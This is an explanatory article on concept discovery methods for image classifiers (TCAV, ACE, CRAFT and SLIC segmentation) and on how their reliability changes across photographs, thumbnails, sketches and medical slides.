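# Automated concept discovery in vision networks and its reliability across image datasets

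## What concept discovery is, and what can differ between image datasets

Concept discovery is a family of methods for finding the visual patterns that a trained image network represents internally, without a person naming those patterns first. These patterns are called concepts. A concept might be a wheel, striped fur or a patch of grass, which a person can recognise across images. Researchers use discovered concepts to explain why a network classifies images as it does, and to identify networks that do so for bad reasons. Researchers developed most of these methods on large colour photographs, so it is unclear how well the methods work on thumbnails, line drawings or medical scans.

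### Pixels, layers and activations

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Its rules come from training, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the scores agree with the labels on example images.

The network turns pixels into scores through a sequence of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes one layer's activations as a three-dimensional block. Two dimensions correspond to positions in the image, and the third corresponds to the layer's detectors, each of which the network applies at every position. In GoogLeNet, the classifier that the article examines, early layers respond to edges and later ones to shapes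 and parts of objects. Several of its detectors respond to floppy ears, but they differ slightly in the droop and length that they respond to most strongly.

An image's activations can be written as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Concept discovery works almost entirely in this activation space.

The older way to explain a classification is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the class score depends on it. The map adds together the contributions of all the detectors at each position, so a bright patch over a dog's head could mean ears, snout or fur. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on photographs that classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heat map did not explain the mistake, but the paper's concept-based method traced it to two patterns: dirt, which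 is common in photographs of shovels, and trousers resembling the ski pants that people wear to clear snow from a driveway.

People also misread saliency maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed on each. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

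### TCAV: testing a concept that a person supplies

The same paper proposed an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Much of the later work uses techniques from TCAV, although it does not itself discover concepts.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, passes both through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, written *v*. Moving an image's activations at this layer along *v* makes them more like those of striped things.

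It remains to check whether such a move raises the zebra score. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations of image *x* at the chosen layer, and let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The sensitivity of the image to the concept is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

that is, the rate at which the score changes when the activations take a very small step along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive:

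TCAV score = (number of zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra images)

An invented example with only two activations shows the arithmetic. Let the concept direction be *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and take four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | *S*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |

For photograph A, the sum is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so photograph B counts as much as photograph A even though its derivative is a tenth of the size.

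A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, a score near 0 that it almost never does, and 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction and therefore a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. The test excluded a misleading result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras at one layer. The results that passed included red for fire engines and, from just 30 pictures per concept, arms for dumbbells.

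TCAV's weak point is its first step, in which a person chooses the concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that TCAV can only test concepts that a person thinks to test. The list of possible concepts is endless, each one needs a set of hand-picked examples, and people may choose the wrong ones. In the astronaut example, an analyst puzzled by the word "shovel" might have tested handles, blades or shades of grey, but would be unlikely to collect pictures of ski pants.

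Discovery methods start from the network and a set of images, group the patterns automatically, and leave a person to inspect the groups afterwards. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), developed by Ghorbani and colleagues, clusters pieces cut from images and then ranks the clusters by TCAV score, so any flaws in the score carry over to the ranking.

### What "reliable" can mean

Papers on concept discovery call their results reliable in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

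Coherence is the degree to which the examples of one concept look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the examples should also look different from those of other concepts. They test this by showing people six images and asking which one does not belong. The answer doesn't depend on the behaviour of the network being explained, so a cluster of blue-sky patches would pass easily even if the network's class score ignored the sky.

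Faithfulness is the degree to which the concepts account for what the explained network does. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones the network uses to classify. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept. The first depends on how well a linear classifier can separate the activations, and the second on how the class score responds, which the derivative measures. Even the derivative can mislead, because a concept's score includes the contribution of other concepts that tend to occur with it, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out. If most of the striped pictures show animals, the "stripes" direction is partly an "animal" direction, and a high score for zebras might be partly due to either.

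Repeatability is whether the same analysis gives the same answer twice. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically for TCAV. Different random pictures give a different boundary and so a different *v*. The variance of *v* shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures, as the variance of an average does. The TCAV score, however, may not stabilise as *N* grows. An analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same network and concept.

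In the example of the four zebras, turning the concept direction by about 21 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.28, 0.96), changes the derivative for photograph B from 0.2 to −0.2. Its vote flips and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5, although the other three votes stay the same. When a concept has little influence, many derivatives are close to zero, and many votes can flip at once. More data does not fix this, so Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a graded one, in which a derivative near zero counts as about half a vote.

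*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that TCAV scores also depend heavily on the choice of layer, and *ICON decomposition* notes that even adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept. An analyst who fixes the layer and the random images will get the same score every time, but this doesn't show that the score would hold under other choices.

### Five sets of images

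Researchers developed most of these methods on ImageNet. The usual version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The images are photographs by design. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction to ImageNet's annotators as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

CIFAR-10 also consists of colour photographs, but they are much smaller. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. ImageNet photographs are commonly used at 224×224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image has. A car wheel that covers a sizeable patch of an ImageNet image may be only four or five pixels across in CIFAR-10.

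QuickDraw contains doodles from an online game, launched in 2016, in which a neural network guesses what the player is drawing. Google's *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018) puts the public collection at 50 million drawings. TensorFlow distributes them as 28×28-pixel greyscale images in 345 categories. Most of each image is blank, and the drawings are made of strokes, with almost no texture or shading.

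ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R keep ImageNet's classes and change the style. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google for black-and-white images using "sketch of" plus the class name, then cleaned the results by hand. The dataset has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. Many are in full colour and some are photographs of solid objects, so ImageNet-R is much more varied than ImageNet-Sketch.

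### Four different changes of dataset

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was fitted on and the images it is then given. The term doesn't specify what differs. When someone reports that a concept method works or fails "beyond ImageNet", any of four things may have changed.

**The explained network was trained on other images.** *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) trains a classifier from scratch on ten QuickDraw classes, including ant, banana and cow, with 8,000 training drawings in each. An ordinary network of this type classifies about 85% of such drawings correctly. Because the network was trained only on drawings, there is no shift between its training images and the drawings it is tested on. The discovery method may still fail if it carries over assumptions from photographs, such as that images divide neatly into textured regions or that distances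 between activations match what people find similar.

A network trained on photographs may perform poorly on drawings. Wang and colleagues tested AlexNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet, on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, and it classified 12% of them correctly. It labeled a drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop, presumably because of the fur. A discovery method that returned the concept "mop strands" for that drawing would look absurd, but it might accurately describe what the network detected. Newer networks do much better. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% accuracy on the same sketches for a simple classifier fitted to the outputs of DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network.

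Lack of colour is probably a smaller part of the problem with line drawings than the loss of most texture and shading, which greyscale photographs keep. When Wang and colleagues converted the CIFAR-10 test photographs to greyscale, the accuracy of a network trained on the dataset's colour photographs fell only from about 92% to 88%. Inverting the colours reduced it to 63%.

**A dictionary fitted on one dataset is applied to another.** A dictionary here is a set of directions in activation space, each standing for one concept, from which a method rebuilds an image's activations. Olson and colleagues fitted dictionaries to ImageNet activations, using small networks called sparse autoencoders, and then applied them unchanged to sketches and artwork. With DINOv2, classification from the dictionary entries was about a point more accurate than from the raw activations on ImageNet-Sketch, but almost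 nine points less accurate on ImageNet-R. The comparison with raw activations separates the accuracy lost through the dictionary from the accuracy the network had already lost.

**The probe images differ from the training images.** Probe images are the images an analyst passes through a network to find, test or name its concepts, and they need not resemble its training images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and explained it twice, using labelled images from ADE20k and from Pascal. A simple method that matches predictions to labelled objects explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal.

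TCAV did no better. For 32 concepts present in both collections, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one concept direction from each collection and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.078, although the directions picked out their concepts reasonably well within each collection. They suspect that the directions differ because the collections contain different mixes of images. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The network was the same throughout, and both sets of probe images were ordinary photographs.

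## How Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) works

ACE takes a trained classifier and a few dozen images of one class, and returns groups of image segments ranked by how consistently they raise the classifier's score for that class. A segment is a connected region cut out of an image, and each group stands for one concept. For the class "police van", a group showing the lettering on the vans ranks high, but one showing the asphalt under them does not.

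Ghorbani, Kim and Wexler (2019) described an early version of the method, called DTCAV, in *Automating interpretability*. The published paper renamed it ACE and kept the main steps and settings.

### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues begin with three requirements for concepts. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept mean something on its own and that different people give it a similar meaning. A patch of zebra stripes meets this requirement, but a single pixel does not. Coherency requires that a concept's examples resemble each other. Importance requires that the concept be necessary for the network to classify images of the class correctly.

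ACE has a step for each requirement. Cutting images into segments is supposed to produce meaningful pieces, clustering the segments is supposed to make the groups coherent, and TCAV measures each group's importance.

The conference's review summary called Ghorbani and colleagues' requirements "somewhat vague". One reviewer pointed out that the first two can conflict, since "car" is a meaningful concept but cars can look very different. ACE groups pieces of images by how similar they look, so it probably works better for textures, colours and distinctive parts than for categories whose members vary a lot.

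### Cutting the images into segments

The analyst starts with 50 training images of the class. A program called SLIC divides each image into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several such programs and chose SLIC as a compromise between speed and patch quality.

ACE runs SLIC three times on each image, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a single pass would find concepts of only one size. The coarse pass can capture a whole face or a wheel, and the fine pass captures patches of colour and texture. The table shows what these settings imply. Its last column gives the factor by which ACE must enlarge a segment to fill the network's input, assuming that segments are roughly square.

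| Segments per image | Segments from 50 images | Average share of the image | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 750 | 6.7% | 3.9 times |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.0% | 7.1 times |
| 80 | 4,000 | 1.25% | 8.9 times |

The initial total is 50 × 145 = 7,250 segments, more than half from the finest pass. The final number is somewhat lower because ACE removes near-duplicates, such as a car window segmented the same way at two resolutions. It finds them by Jaccard similarity, which is the area two segments share divided by the area they cover together.

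A reviewer asked Ghorbani and colleagues whether the choice of 50 images depended on the dataset. They replied that TCAV works with as few as 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and that 50 images had been enough for ImageNet classes, possibly because the relevant concepts appear in so many of the images. Whether 50 is enough therefore depends more on the dataset than on ACE. If a concept appeared in only one image in twenty, a sample of 50 would contain it two or three times, fewer than those 10 to 20 examples.

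### Resizing the segments

The network accepts only square images of a fixed size, but segments are small and irregular, so ACE enlarges each one to the full input size. According to the main text of the published paper, ACE ignores aspect ratio when it does this, while the appendix describes padding with grey. These descriptions can both be true if ACE fills the space around the segment inside its bounding box with grey, then stretches the box. In the early version, Ghorbani and colleagues filled the empty area with the pixel value 117, a mid-grey that becomes zero when the network rescales its input.

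The resized segments can look quite unlike ordinary photographs. A strip of lamp post becomes a wide slab, and a patch of fur a tenth of the photograph's width fills the whole frame, blurred by the enlargement and perhaps surrounded by grey. In *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrugge (2025) credits ACE with promising results on understandability but criticizes the need to fill in around the segments. Grobrugge also argues that methods of this kind tend to face a trade-off between understandable concepts and a faithful measure of what those concepts contribute.

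A reviewer also raised the issue of resizing. Ghorbani and colleagues accepted that it could add noise in some settings, but said that ImageNet classifiers tolerate changes in aspect ratio fairly well and that they had found the same for ACE in their own experiments. But a network that tolerates stretching may not tolerate ninefold enlargement, and training on objects of a fixed size wouldn't push a network to tolerate either.

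### Clustering the segments by their activations

ACE then passes each resized segment through the network and records its activations at one layer. The main experiments used "mixed_8", a late layer of Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. ACE treats segments with nearby activations as similar.

ACE groups the segments with k-means clustering. It places 25 centres in activation space, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. With 7,250 segments and 25 clusters, the average cluster has 290 members. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried methods that choose the number of clusters automatically. One of these, affinity propagation, typically produced between 30 and 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. K-means gave the best results once they added a pruning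 rule that keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centre.

Pruning keeps at most 1,000 segments (25 clusters × 40 segments), or about one in seven. An average cluster loses 250 of its 290 members, so the analyst sees only the most typical segments in each cluster.

ACE then removes whole clusters that are too rare or too small. In the early version, a cluster could survive in any of three ways:

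- Its segments come from more than half of the 50 images. The ball in basketball photographs qualifies in this way, since there is usually just one ball per picture but nearly every picture has one.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 40. Hands in basketball photographs are an example.
- It has more than 80 segments, from more than a tenth of the images. A crowd of spectators appears in few photographs, but where it does appear it fills a large area that SLIC cuts into many pieces.

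The size conditions make sense only if ACE counts segments before pruning, because pruning leaves at most 40 in each cluster. All these thresholds are rules of thumb chosen on ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues, who developed the later method CRAFT, describe ACE as a proof of concept that needs heuristics to remove outliers.

In principle, a person could sort the segments, and Ghorbani and colleagues present clustering as a replacement for that person. In ACE, the same network is therefore both the explained network, whose behaviour the analyst wants to understand, and the similarity network, whose activations determine which segments are grouped together. If two patches produce similar activations but don't look alike to people, ACE will still group them as one concept.

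By default, the released code for *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) uses a different similarity network from the published experiments. The example in the instructions explains the class "zebra" with GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and takes activations from a middle layer called "mixed4c". Inception-V3 is available as an option, but the download includes trained weights only for GoogLeNet.

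The main script also turns on an option called "channel_mean", which averages each detector's activations over all positions in the segment, as shown in the excerpt on Snyk's *How to use the tcav.utils function in tcav*. The clustering then depends on which patterns a segment contains, not on where they lie. This works better for textures, which look much the same throughout, than for faces, because the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth no longer counts unless a single detector responds to the whole arrangement.

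### Scoring the clusters with TCAV

TCAV then uses each surviving cluster as a set of example pictures, in place of pictures an analyst would have collected, and contrasts them with random images as before. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the scores on images of the class other than the 50 that the segments came from.

A statistical test then removes any cluster whose scores do not differ from those of random images used in its place. The instructions for the released code recommend more than 20 sets of random images, and the example uses 40. The original work on TCAV typically used 500 repetitions.

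This comparison may be flawed because the segments are enlarged cut-outs surrounded by grey, whereas the random images in the released code are ordinary ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier could separate the two partly by the grey and the blur, regardless of what the segments show, and the concept direction would then partly reflect those differences. The statistical test might not detect this, because the random images it substitutes for the cluster are also whole photographs.

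The rankings are often plausible, but some suggest weaknesses in the network. Players' jerseys and the wooden floor ranked above the ball for "basketball", and the lights ranked above the horses for "carousel". For the European gallinule, a water bird, the grass in the background scored 0.73 and parts of the bird only 0.46. Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the network might not recognise the bird reliably in other surroundings, and suggested training it on photographs with more varied backgrounds.

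The gallinule scores may be misleading. A score near 0.5, such as 0.46, implies that the bird's plumage has no consistent effect on whether the network recognises it, which would be odd. The segmentation may be the cause, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that this class would have benefited from a segment containing the entire bird. Even the coarsest setting cuts an image into 15 pieces, so any object that fills much more than a fifteenth of the photograph is likely to be split.

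### Whether people recognise the concepts

All the evidence for ACE in the original work comes from one ImageNet-trained network, Inception-V3, and ImageNet photographs from 100 randomly chosen classes out of 1,000. The only other images were hand-labelled ones used for comparison in the first test with people.

That test was the odd-one-out task with six images, in which guessing would be right 17% of the time. Thirty people each answered 34 questions, the first four for practice. Fifteen of the remaining questions used randomly chosen concepts that ACE had discovered, and fifteen used concepts from Broden, a collection in which people had labelled objects, parts and textures by hand. Participants picked the odd image out 99% of the time for the discovered concepts (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15).

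This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, but poor evidence that they are more coherent than hand-labelled ones, because both scores are near the maximum and differ by only a third of a question per person. Pruning must also have raised the discovered groups' score, since people judged only segments from the centre of each cluster. The test doesn't show whether the other 250 or so segments would have looked as uniform, which affects how far the concept applies to the class as a whole.

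A second test measured whether people found the discovered concepts meaningful. Thirty participants compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept segments as more meaningful about 96% of the time. When they described each concept in one word, on average 56% gave the most common word for that concept and 77% gave one of the two most common.

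One reviewer found the 77% hard to interpret and asked how similar the participants' answers were. Ghorbani and colleagues replied that two participants gave the same answer, on average, to 5.8 of the 15 questions. So people almost always saw that the segments had something in common, but two people gave it the same name less than 40% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement is harmless, such as when people use synonyms, but the answers to a single question could include "bike", "wheel" and "motorbike", and saying that the network relies on wheels is quite different from saying that it relies on motorbikes.

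### Whether the concepts matter to the network

The tests with people concern coherence and meaning. To test importance, the researchers changed images and watched what happened to the network's classifications.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* describes two tests of the discovered concepts. Both divide test images into segments and assign each segment to the nearest concept in activation space. The first test adds the segments to a blank image one concept at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, to find the "smallest sufficient concepts", the fewest that allow a correct classification. The second deletes concepts from the complete image in the same order to find the "smallest destroying concepts", the fewest whose removal prevents a correct classification.

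In the early version, Ghorbani and colleagues found that adding back the five highest-scoring concepts restored about 90% of the original accuracy, while adding back the five lowest-scoring concepts restored about 20%. Deleting the top five caused the network to misclassify more than 60% of the images it had originally classified correctly, while deleting the bottom five made little difference. Adding or deleting concepts in random order gave results between the two.

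The large gap between the top and bottom concepts is the best evidence in the original work that ACE's ranking reflects what the network uses, but it doesn't show that TCAV scores alone are responsible. High-scoring concepts may cover more of the image, or more of the main object, and restoring a larger area would help the network whatever the area contained. Ordering the concepts at random does not control for area. The test images are also full of holes, and a network may fail because of the holes rather than the missing content.

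The stitching experiment removed the object's overall shape. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues scattered segments from the top concepts at random positions on a blank canvas, made 100 such collages, and counted how many the network assigned to the class. They chose the number of concepts separately for each class to maximize this count.

On average, the network assigned 39.6% of the collages to the right class. The chance rate with 1,000 classes is 0.1%, although the paper gives it as 0.001%. The network correctly classified only about 1% of collages made from the five lowest-scoring concepts, so using pieces of the right photographs does not explain the result by itself.

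Success rates varied sharply between classes. More than 80% of the collages succeeded for zebras, leopards and drilling platforms, but almost none did for police vans, bullet trains and jinrikishas (rickshaws). A jumble of striped patches with no legs, head or outline was enough for "zebra". About half of the 100 classes passed a threshold of 40%, and their success rate averaged more than 70%. Together with the overall average, this implies that the other half averaged below roughly 10%.

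ACE therefore works best for classes that the network recognises by local patterns. When the network also relies on how the parts are arranged, a list of parts leaves out essential information, even if each part is coherent. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret the successful collages as a sign that the network's reasoning is shallow.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

The published paper's main caveat is that ACE depends on the network to measure how similar segments are. ACE has no other check on whether two segments show the same thing. To justify this reliance, Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier findings that simple linear classifiers can pick out concepts from activations, and that distances inside deep networks resemble human judgements of similarity.

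When the assumption fails, ACE can return a group that makes no sense to people. Ghorbani and colleagues report that this was rare, and that no incoherent group was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. They leave open whether such groups are a fault of the method or correctly show that the network treats things as alike when people do not. An analyst should discard a faulty group, but one that correctly shows the network confusing two unrelated things may be the most useful finding in the analysis.

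ACE can also split what people would regard as one concept. In one class it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. The network may represent them differently, or 25 clusters may have been too many for that class. Duplicates distort the ranking, since three versions of the sea can take three of the top five places and push other concepts down.

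ACE can't find concepts that don't correspond to a patch of pixels. A network could use symmetry, the number of objects or their relative positions, for example, but no single segment contains these. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE may miss more abstract concepts, and suggest adjusting the segmentation to each class, since a city scene probably contains more concepts than a landscape.

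One reviewer objected most strongly to a sentence in the submitted paper claiming that ACE removes the need for people to look for concepts. The reviewer wrote that segmentation programs can extract garbage, and that nobody can find a network's faults from garbage concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues agreed to delete the sentence and to present ACE as an aid to human experts. The reviewer also noted that ACE resembles dictionary learning, which fits a set of directions to activations. Ghorbani and colleagues replied that a more sophisticated version of dictionary learning might reduce the need to segment images.

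## Cutting small, grey and sparse images into segments

ACE can only group the segments it is given. If the segmentation program splits a wheel in two or merges it with the road, no later step can recover the wheel.

### How SLIC forms segments

*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) describes SLIC as an adaptation of k-means, the clustering procedure that ACE later applies to the segments. SLIC clusters pixels, representing each one as a list of five numbers. Two give the pixel's position, and the other three give its colour in CIELAB, a colour system with one channel for lightness (*l*), one running from green to red (*a*) and one from blue to yellow (*b*). Small distances in CIELAB correspond fairly well to perceived differences in colour.

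For an image of *N* pixels and a target of *k* segments, SLIC places *k* centres on a grid with spacing *S* = √(*N*/*k*). It shifts each centre to the smoothest spot in the surrounding 3×3 block of pixels, so no centre starts on an edge. SLIC then runs the k-means steps, usually ten times, assigning each pixel to the nearest centre within reach. Finally, it reassigns pixels cut off from the rest of their segment.

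"Nearest" combines colour and position:

*D* = √(*d*<sub>c</sub>² + *m*²(*d*<sub>s</sub>/*S*)²)

Here *d*<sub>c</sub> is the distance between the two colours in CIELAB, *d*<sub>s</sub> is the distance in pixels, and *m* is the compactness setting. At the default of *m* = 10, a distance of one grid interval counts as much as a colour difference of 10. A higher *m* gives rounder, more regular segments, and a lower one gives ragged segments that follow outlines more closely. *SLIC Superpixels*, an earlier report by the same group (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues), explains the choice of 10 as roughly the largest CIELAB distance that still matches perceived colour difference.

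SLIC performs well on colour photographs. Achanta and colleagues cut a standard set of 321×481 photographs into about 500 segments each, averaging about 310 pixels, and found that the segment boundaries captured 82% of the edges people had drawn by hand. ACE sets SLIC to produce 15 to 80 segments per image. This gives far fewer boundaries, so ACE's segments probably follow objects less closely than the 82% suggests, even on ImageNet.

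### Images without colour

For greyscale images, *d*<sub>c</sub> becomes the difference in lightness alone. SLIC runs as before, but it can no longer find a boundary between two colours of equal lightness.

In an invented photograph, a red petal with colour (50, 40, 20) lies against a green leaf with colour (50, −30, 30). Both have lightness 50. The spacing *S* for 80 segments at 299×299 is 33.4 pixels. One petal pixel lies 10 pixels from a centre on the leaf and 23 pixels from a centre on the petal.

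| Version of the photograph | *D* to the leaf centre | *D* to the petal centre | The pixel joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70.8 | 6.9 | the petal |
| Greyscale | 3.0 | 6.9 | the leaf |

Removing two channels can reduce a colour distance but never increase it, while the position term stays the same. At the same *m*, greyscale segments will therefore tend to be more compact and follow outlines less closely. Lowering *m* can compensate, but it can't restore an edge that is missing from the greyscale image.

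Many greyscale images keep the edges that matter. Achanta and colleagues show that SLIC segments help outline mitochondria in electron micrographs of neural tissue. A three-dimensional version of the segments worked better than plain cubes of similar size.

Colour images can also segment poorly. In *Superpixel Pre-Segmentation of HER2 Slides for Efficient Annotation*, Öttl, Mönius and colleagues (2022) applied SLIC to breast-cancer tissue stained to show a particular protein. They scored the boundaries against hand-drawn ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and standard SLIC peaked at 0.26. Converting the colours to channels that match the stains, and reducing the influence of the channel that mainly shows cell nuclei, raised the peak to 0.32. Merging similar neighbouring segments raised it further, to 0.45, because the tissue regions vary much more in size than SLIC's segments do. Features from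 a network pretrained on photographs did worse than standard SLIC at nearly all segment sizes. The test set was only four image patches, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but SLIC's defaults clearly did not suit these slides.

### Images that are mostly blank

In a line drawing, most pixels are identical. Where all the nearby centres lie on blank paper, *d*<sub>c</sub> is zero for every blank pixel, so only position matters. The blank area is then divided into roughly square tiles, whatever the value of *m*.

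SLIC moves each starting centre to the smoothest spot in the surrounding 3×3 block, which beside a thin stroke is blank paper. On a 28×28 drawing cut into 50 segments, that block covers more than half of an average segment, so few centres will start on ink. A black pixel differs equally in lightness from all the centres on white paper, so in the first round it joins the nearest one, and a stroke is cut wherever it crosses from one tile to the next. Later rounds can partly repair this, since a segment with some ink in it has a darker average and takes in more ink from its neighbours. Whether a whole stroke ends up in one segment depends on its width, on *m* and on where the grid falls.

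Blank tiles are hard for ACE's filters to remove. They produce almost identical activations, so they form a tight cluster, and they come from nearly every drawing, so the cluster easily passes the rule that removes rare concepts. The rule against duplicates doesn't remove them either, because it applies to overlapping segments and the tiles lie side by side. Only the statistical test on TCAV scores could still reject "blank paper" as a concept, and that test compares the tiles with whole images.

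### How many pixels a segment contains

The table gives the average number of pixels per segment at ACE's three settings.

| Image size | 15 segments | 50 segments | 80 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299×299 (Inception-V3 input) | 5,960 | 1,788 | 1,118 |
| 224×224 (common ImageNet size) | 3,345 | 1,004 | 627 |
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 68 | 20 | 13 |
| 28×28 (QuickDraw) | 52 | 16 | 10 |

When a 299×299 image is cut at the finest setting, the average segment has more pixels than an entire CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same setting gives segments that average less than 4×4 pixels, which are unlikely to show anything a person could name.

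An analyst can ask for fewer segments. Five per CIFAR-10 image gives about 205 pixels each, or a patch about 14 pixels across. If the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and takes 32×32 inputs, ACE enlarges that patch 2.2 times per side. If the similarity network is an ImageNet classifier with 299×299 inputs, the factor is about 21, and each original pixel is spread over about 437 input pixels. For ACE's smallest segments on a 299×299 photograph, each original pixel is spread over 80.

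However, asking for fewer segments makes it harder to isolate small parts of an object. A car wheel four or five pixels across takes up only about a tenth of a 205-pixel segment, and the rest might be door, road and shadow. Segments small enough to isolate the wheel would contain only about 20 pixels. With thumbnails, the analyst therefore has to choose between segments that are small relative to the scene and segments that are rich in detail, whereas a segment of an ImageNet photograph can be both.

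The size at which ACE's code segments an image could also matter. The instructions for the released code don't specify it, but they require custom networks to provide their input shape, so the code may well resize whole images to that shape before segmenting them. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 299×299 would then yield segments of 1,118 pixels, each containing the information of only 13 original pixels. Enlarging first probably makes little difference to the shapes of the segments, because *k* fixes their number and the formula divides distances by *S*, but it would soften the edges that SLIC relies on.

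### Why a segment is an unusual input

Cropping a segment, surrounding it with grey and enlarging it can each change its activations, and therefore the cluster that ACE puts it in.

The grey around an ACE segment enters the network as zero, but later layers add constants, so a flat grey area still produces activations. Early layers also detect the border between the segment and the grey as an edge, so two segments with similar outlines may end up close together in activation space even if their contents differ. By default, the released code averages activations over all positions, so if a segment fills 60% of its box, the other 40% of the average comes from positions that are mostly grey.

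The problem is probably worse for drawings. Mid-grey is an ordinary value in a photograph, but black-and-white drawings have no large grey areas, so for a network trained on them, the grey filling would be the part of the input that differs most from the training data.

Enlarging a segment changes the scale of its textures. It thickens the hairs in a patch of fur, for example, so detectors for fine fur may no longer respond. Stretching a segment to a square distorts its shape. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues warn in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that this can put tall and wide examples of the same concept in different clusters.

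Grobrugge tested these effects on ImageNet photographs by comparing three ways of feeding segments to a network. The first kept the segment at its original size and position and filled everything outside it with grey. The second cropped and enlarged the segment, as ACE does. The third, called input masking, avoided both the grey and the enlargement. Grobrugge then deleted or restored concepts in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy changed. Input masking gave the most faithful ranking, and the other two methods, both of which used grey, did about equally badly.

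Grobrugge was surprised that the grey methods were so similar, and concluded that distorting scale and aspect ratio harms explanations. The experiment is better evidence against grey filling than against enlargement. A segment covering 1% of a photograph leaves 99% of the frame grey at its original size, and far less after cropping. Enlargement may do very little harm, or the reduction in grey may cancel out the harm it does.

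### Square crops and crops guided by activations

CRAFT, the method by Fel and colleagues that traced the "shovel" mistake to ski pants, avoids grey filling by taking square crops. It then groups the crops by decomposing their activations. The crops contain only real image content, but CRAFT still has to resize them. Their boundaries also don't depend on what is in the picture, so a crop can cut through an object or, in a line drawing, be blank.

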